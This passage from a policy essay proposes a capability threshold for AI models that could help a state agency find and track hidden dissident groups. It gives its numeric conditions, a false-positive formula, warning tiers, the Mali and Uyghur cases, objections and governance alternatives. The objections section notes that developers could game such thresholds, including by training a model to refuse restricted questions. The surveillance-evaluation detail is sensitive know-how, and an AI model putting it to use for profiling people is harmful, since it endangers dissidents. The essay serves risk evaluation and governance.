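| Agency, staff and data | Uplift depends on who has the model | A developer could test a hobbyist with a search engine and conclude that the model was safe |
| Half of the group | The harm depends on how many people the agency reaches | A model that found ten careless people would qualify |
| 10 million people | False flags increase with the number of people searched | A good result on a few hundred accounts would qualify |
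| 90% precision | The agency has to check its list or act on it | A list of the whole population would "find" every dissident |
| One year | People move, change phones and go quiet | One correct guess about where someone was would qualify |
| Under $100 | Cost limits how many people a government can watch | A model that cut the price from $1 million to $100,000 a person would qualify, though few governments could afford it |
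| A tenth of the 2021 cost | The model has to make a difference | An agency that already had a membership list would qualify with a spreadsheet |

The one-year condition means the agency must find more than 5,000 targets at the start if it will lose some and can't replace them. If it lost 5% of its remaining targets each month, it would have to start with about 9,250 of the 10,000 to have 5,000 left after twelve months. If it lost 1% a month, it would need about 5,640.

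The tenfold factor comes from Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb for new surveillance techniques, which they admit is arbitrary, and it is just as arbitrary here. A repressive government might not need 90% precision, so a real threshold might require less.

A framework can be this detailed. For new biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, and uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. One way for models to reach its threshold for automated AI research is to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times a competitive cost.

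Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists six things that a test of a dangerous capability should measure. The illustrative threshold includes four of them in some form: the harmful outcome, the actor and its existing resources, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale or expertise. Musheno's fifth item is the human work and physical constraints that remain, which here would include making arrests.

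The sixth, whether the capability also helps defenders, is missing. A dissident could ask a model which of their old posts could identify them, then delete those posts. Evaluators could measure this benefit by letting half of the hidden group use the model before the search begins. It would probably be small against an agency that already holds copies of the deleted posts.

### Changing one number at a time

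Let $N$ be the population, $T$ the size of the hidden group, $r$ the recall, $q$ the required precision and $c$ the cost limit per dissident tracked. The highest false positive rate that a model can have is

$$\text{FPR}_{\max} = \frac{rT(1-q)}{q(N-T)}$$

and the most that the agency can spend per inhabitant is $rTc/N$. The table changes one number in each row and leaves the others alone.

| Change | False flags allowed per million other people | Budget per inhabitant |
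|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 5 cents |
| Recall of 90% | 100 | 9 cents |
| Recall of 10% | 11 | 1 cent |
| Precision of 99% | 5 | 5 cents |
| Precision of 50% | 501 | 5 cents |
| 100 million people | 5.6 | 0.5 cents |
| 1,000 dissidents | 5.6 | 0.5 cents |
| 100,000 dissidents | 561 | 50 cents |
| Cost limit of $1,000 | 56 | 50 cents |

Both limits depend heavily on the group's share of the population. Making the group ten times smaller, or the population ten times larger, makes both limits about ten times stricter. A filter that costs one cent per person would then exceed the whole budget. A country with ten times as many people and ten times as many dissidents would have the same limits.

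In the recall rows, a model that finds fewer people has to be cheaper and make fewer mistakes, because the agency spreads the cost of scanning everyone over fewer successes. Lowering the minimum recall to 10% would still bring more models over the threshold, because any model that found half of the group would continue to qualify.

Raising the cost limit to $1,000 could change the result at the computing prices assumed above. The agency could then afford 15 minutes of review a week for each person on its list. Review and computing would cost about $900 per dissident, excluding software. The agency would need about 36 analysts instead of three, so the staff condition would have to change too.

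The baseline factor has a less predictable effect. With a factor of two, an agency might cross the threshold through ordinary software improvements. With a factor of 100, a GPS tracker would count as a breakthrough compared with following a radio beeper, but a model that made surveillance 50 times cheaper wouldn't.

### A warning tier

A developer can't run a year-long test on every new model, so it needs a lower tier that shorter tests can trigger. The numbers in this sketch are again invented.

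| Tier | What the agency could do with the model | Evidence that would trigger it | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Find a tenth of the group at 50% precision and track them for a month, at half the 2021 cost | A privacy benchmark score above a level fixed in advance, success at choosing targets in a simulated city, or a confirmed case of misuse on a national scale | Runs the full study, checks customers who upload bulk personal data, and delays any release of the weights |
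| Upper | Meet the full threshold | A controlled study of the whole chain, with and without the model | Restricts access to the relevant abilities, protects the weights from theft, and releases the model only if the safeguards hold |

The evidence for the warning tier justifies testing whether an agency could do what the tier describes, but doesn't prove that it could. Once a model reaches this tier, the developer should have to show which condition of the full threshold the model fails. If the developer can't, it should treat the model as having crossed the full threshold. This is the precautionary rule that OpenAI used for Astra, but limited to models that have already given some cause for concern.

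A simulated city of about 125,000 residents, like the one Semenov and Dorofeev built, would be large enough for a first test of the upper tier. At the same base rate, it would contain 125 dissidents, and the model would have to find 63 of them. The model could wrongly flag at most two of the other residents if the evaluators wanted to be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below the limit. The evaluators would still have to show that the result carried over to real people, whose messages are messier than simulated ones.

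Crossing the upper tier wouldn't automatically block a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates thresholds for what a model can do from thresholds for whether releasing it with safeguards is acceptable. A company could reasonably offer public access to a model above the surveillance threshold if the company could reliably detect bulk profiling, but releasing the weights would be much harder to justify.

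### Hard cases

The Mali platform has national reach, and its features suggest that it could keep track of people. According to Anthropic, it can recognise a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and maintain watch lists tied to particular areas. But nobody has published its recall, precision or full cost, or what a foreign supplier would have charged for something similar. The evidence would easily trigger the warning tier, but it isn't enough to establish that Claude had crossed the upper one.

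The Mali case is also why the threshold includes the words "or a system built with it". Claude wrote the software but doesn't produce the dossiers, so a test of Claude as an analyst would have missed its main contribution. Only a separate study of tool-building would measure that contribution.

Suppose police have a court order to track 20 suspected kidnappers for a month and use a model to help. That use is far too small to meet the threshold, and most people would welcome it. But if the same model could also track 5,000 dissidents, it has crossed the threshold whether or not the police have an order. The order affects which safeguards are appropriate. The developer might allow searches for people named in an order and block searches of a whole population, but it would have trouble checking whether the order was genuine or the court independent.

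The threshold performs worst when a movement depends on very few people. The operator behind the operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria also planned to use mass reporting and fake accounts against exiled Uyghur journalists, especially those at the news outlet *Uyghur Post*. Silencing a handful of journalists could do more damage than tracking thousands of their readers, but it would fall far below a threshold of 5,000.

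Evaluators could give important people more weight. If 50 organisers count for 200 points each and the other 9,950 dissidents for one point each, finding only the organisers gives a weighted recall of just over 50%. The cost limit would then have to apply to the whole operation, because a limit of $100 per person would allow only $5,000 for finding all 50. With the original budget of $500,000, the agency could spend $10,000 on each organiser.

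The weights would be guesses about who matters in politics, and a model may add little when the targets are already famous. Weighting is worth doing mainly for organisers whose role is secret.

A model would never cut costs to a tenth for a state that already tracks everyone, because that state can already find the group. A developer that used this state as its baseline could conclude that no model was dangerous. The threshold therefore describes a reference agency with the tools of 2021. A model might then cross the threshold without adding to what the tracking state can do, but the developer can't know which other governments will get the model.

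### Objections

Surveillance is an awkward fit for frontier frameworks because "dissident" is a political label, and governments disagree about who is a dissident and who is a terrorist. The Frontier Model Forum notes that governments generally recognise the dangers now in those frameworks, whereas cultural differences might affect how people see other AI risks.

Evaluators can run the test without settling who deserves the label. They can invent an association, assign people to it and tell them to hide their membership, then ask the model to find the members. Membership is then a matter of fact, and finding members takes much the same skill whether the group is a trade union or a criminal gang. This works less well for loose categories such as "sympathisers", so evaluators should test several kinds of group. A company makes a political judgment when it decides whether this skill is dangerous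 enough to restrict, and it can't avoid that judgment by leaving surveillance out.

Setting a number wouldn't give a government permission to track 4,999 people, since the threshold decides how a developer must protect a model and usage policies would still forbid the tracking. The developer is more likely to exploit the number, by releasing a model that scores 49% or by choosing a test on which it does badly. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers interviewed about red lines for automated AI research raised the related problem that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the further it drifts from the risk it should capture.

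xAI's framework illustrates the danger of choosing a number because it is easy to measure. As of late 2025, its threshold for biological and chemical risks required the model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). That is a compliance rate, so a company could meet the requirement by training a very capable model to refuse. Hidden tests and independent evaluators would make a surveillance threshold harder to game. So would a general condition in words, like the one in Google's manipulation level, that applies even when a model narrowly misses a number.

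Weaker models, including downloadable ones, may already be capable enough for this kind of surveillance, which would make the threshold too late for decisions about new releases. This is the most serious of the objections, and running the test on existing models would settle much of it. If a downloadable model passed, safeguards on newer models could no longer prevent such surveillance, and governments would need to limit what agencies may collect.

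A company might also argue that withholding its own model would change little, which is probably true for a rich state with several suppliers. A state with few engineers could be set back months or years, but not if it loses access after the system is finished, as Mali showed. In its policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it doesn't think one developer can keep the overall risk low. A surveillance threshold could be handled the same way, starting as an industry recommendation while each company does the testing regardless of its competitors.

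Finally, publishing the tests could teach people how to spy. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough about their methods and limitations to allow auditing, but not instructions that would enable misuse. Anthropic plans to give some outside reviewers nearly complete versions of its risk reports and ask them to comment publicly on whether its redactions are reasonable. A surveillance test could go through the same kind of review, though the value of that review would depend largely on the reviewers' independence.

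### Alternatives to a capability threshold

Governments usually regulate what people do with AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They found that prohibitions cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". None of the 19 jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

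Like a usage policy, a ban on use can depend on who is searching and why. The EU AI Act bans social scoring, some kinds of biometric categorisation and certain uses of real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition by police in public places. But the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and none of its bans clearly covers an agency that uses a language model to read people's messages and find organisers. The red-lines post describes a ban on behaviour, which would be much broader and would also stop a model from helping with legitimate searches, because the model often lacks information about why someone wants to find a person.

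Customer checks help decide who may obtain a capability, a question that frameworks mostly neglect. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticises them for concentrating on what developers must do as capability rises, and proposes levels of access, which could use the same thresholds and evaluations. For surveillance, an ordinary subscriber might get help with a single public record, while only vetted organisations could process records on thousands of people. The Mali consultant needed just one subscription, so a check on anyone working with national phone data might have stopped the project early. However, customers can lie, and checks do little to stop a genuine security agency.

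Contracts can set limits for that kind of customer, at least while the customer accepts them. The limits in dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were already in the contract they renewed in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Legal Report*. The department sought new terms in January 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a judge blocked the department's blacklisting of Anthropic in August and that the government was expected to appeal. Anthropic was also fighting a designation under another law. A Pentagon official has insisted that the company remains a supply-chain risk despite a court ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. A supplier can therefore defend a contractual limit in court, but the customer may look for another supplier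 in the meantime.

Such a contract is hard to enforce even when both sides accept it. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, points out that government contracts often require the company to retain no data, so the company can't see whether the agency is keeping its promise. Forethought would put more of the responsibility on legislatures and courts. Its proposals for the United States include comprehensive logs of how agencies use AI, automatic reports of suspicious activity to oversight bodies, and an end to the loophole that lets agencies buy data from brokers. Congress could attach such rules to the defence and intelligence bills it must pass every year.

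These laws would apply to every model an agency used, including downloaded ones. No developer's threshold can cover all of those. Forethought also explains that the laws may become more necessary as models improve, because an agency that replaces its analysts with a model has fewer people who could refuse orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. But logs and reports protect people only if somebody outside the agency can read them and act. Where the government controls parliament and the courts, the developer's decisions about who gets the model and whether to release its weights may be among the few limits the government can't remove.
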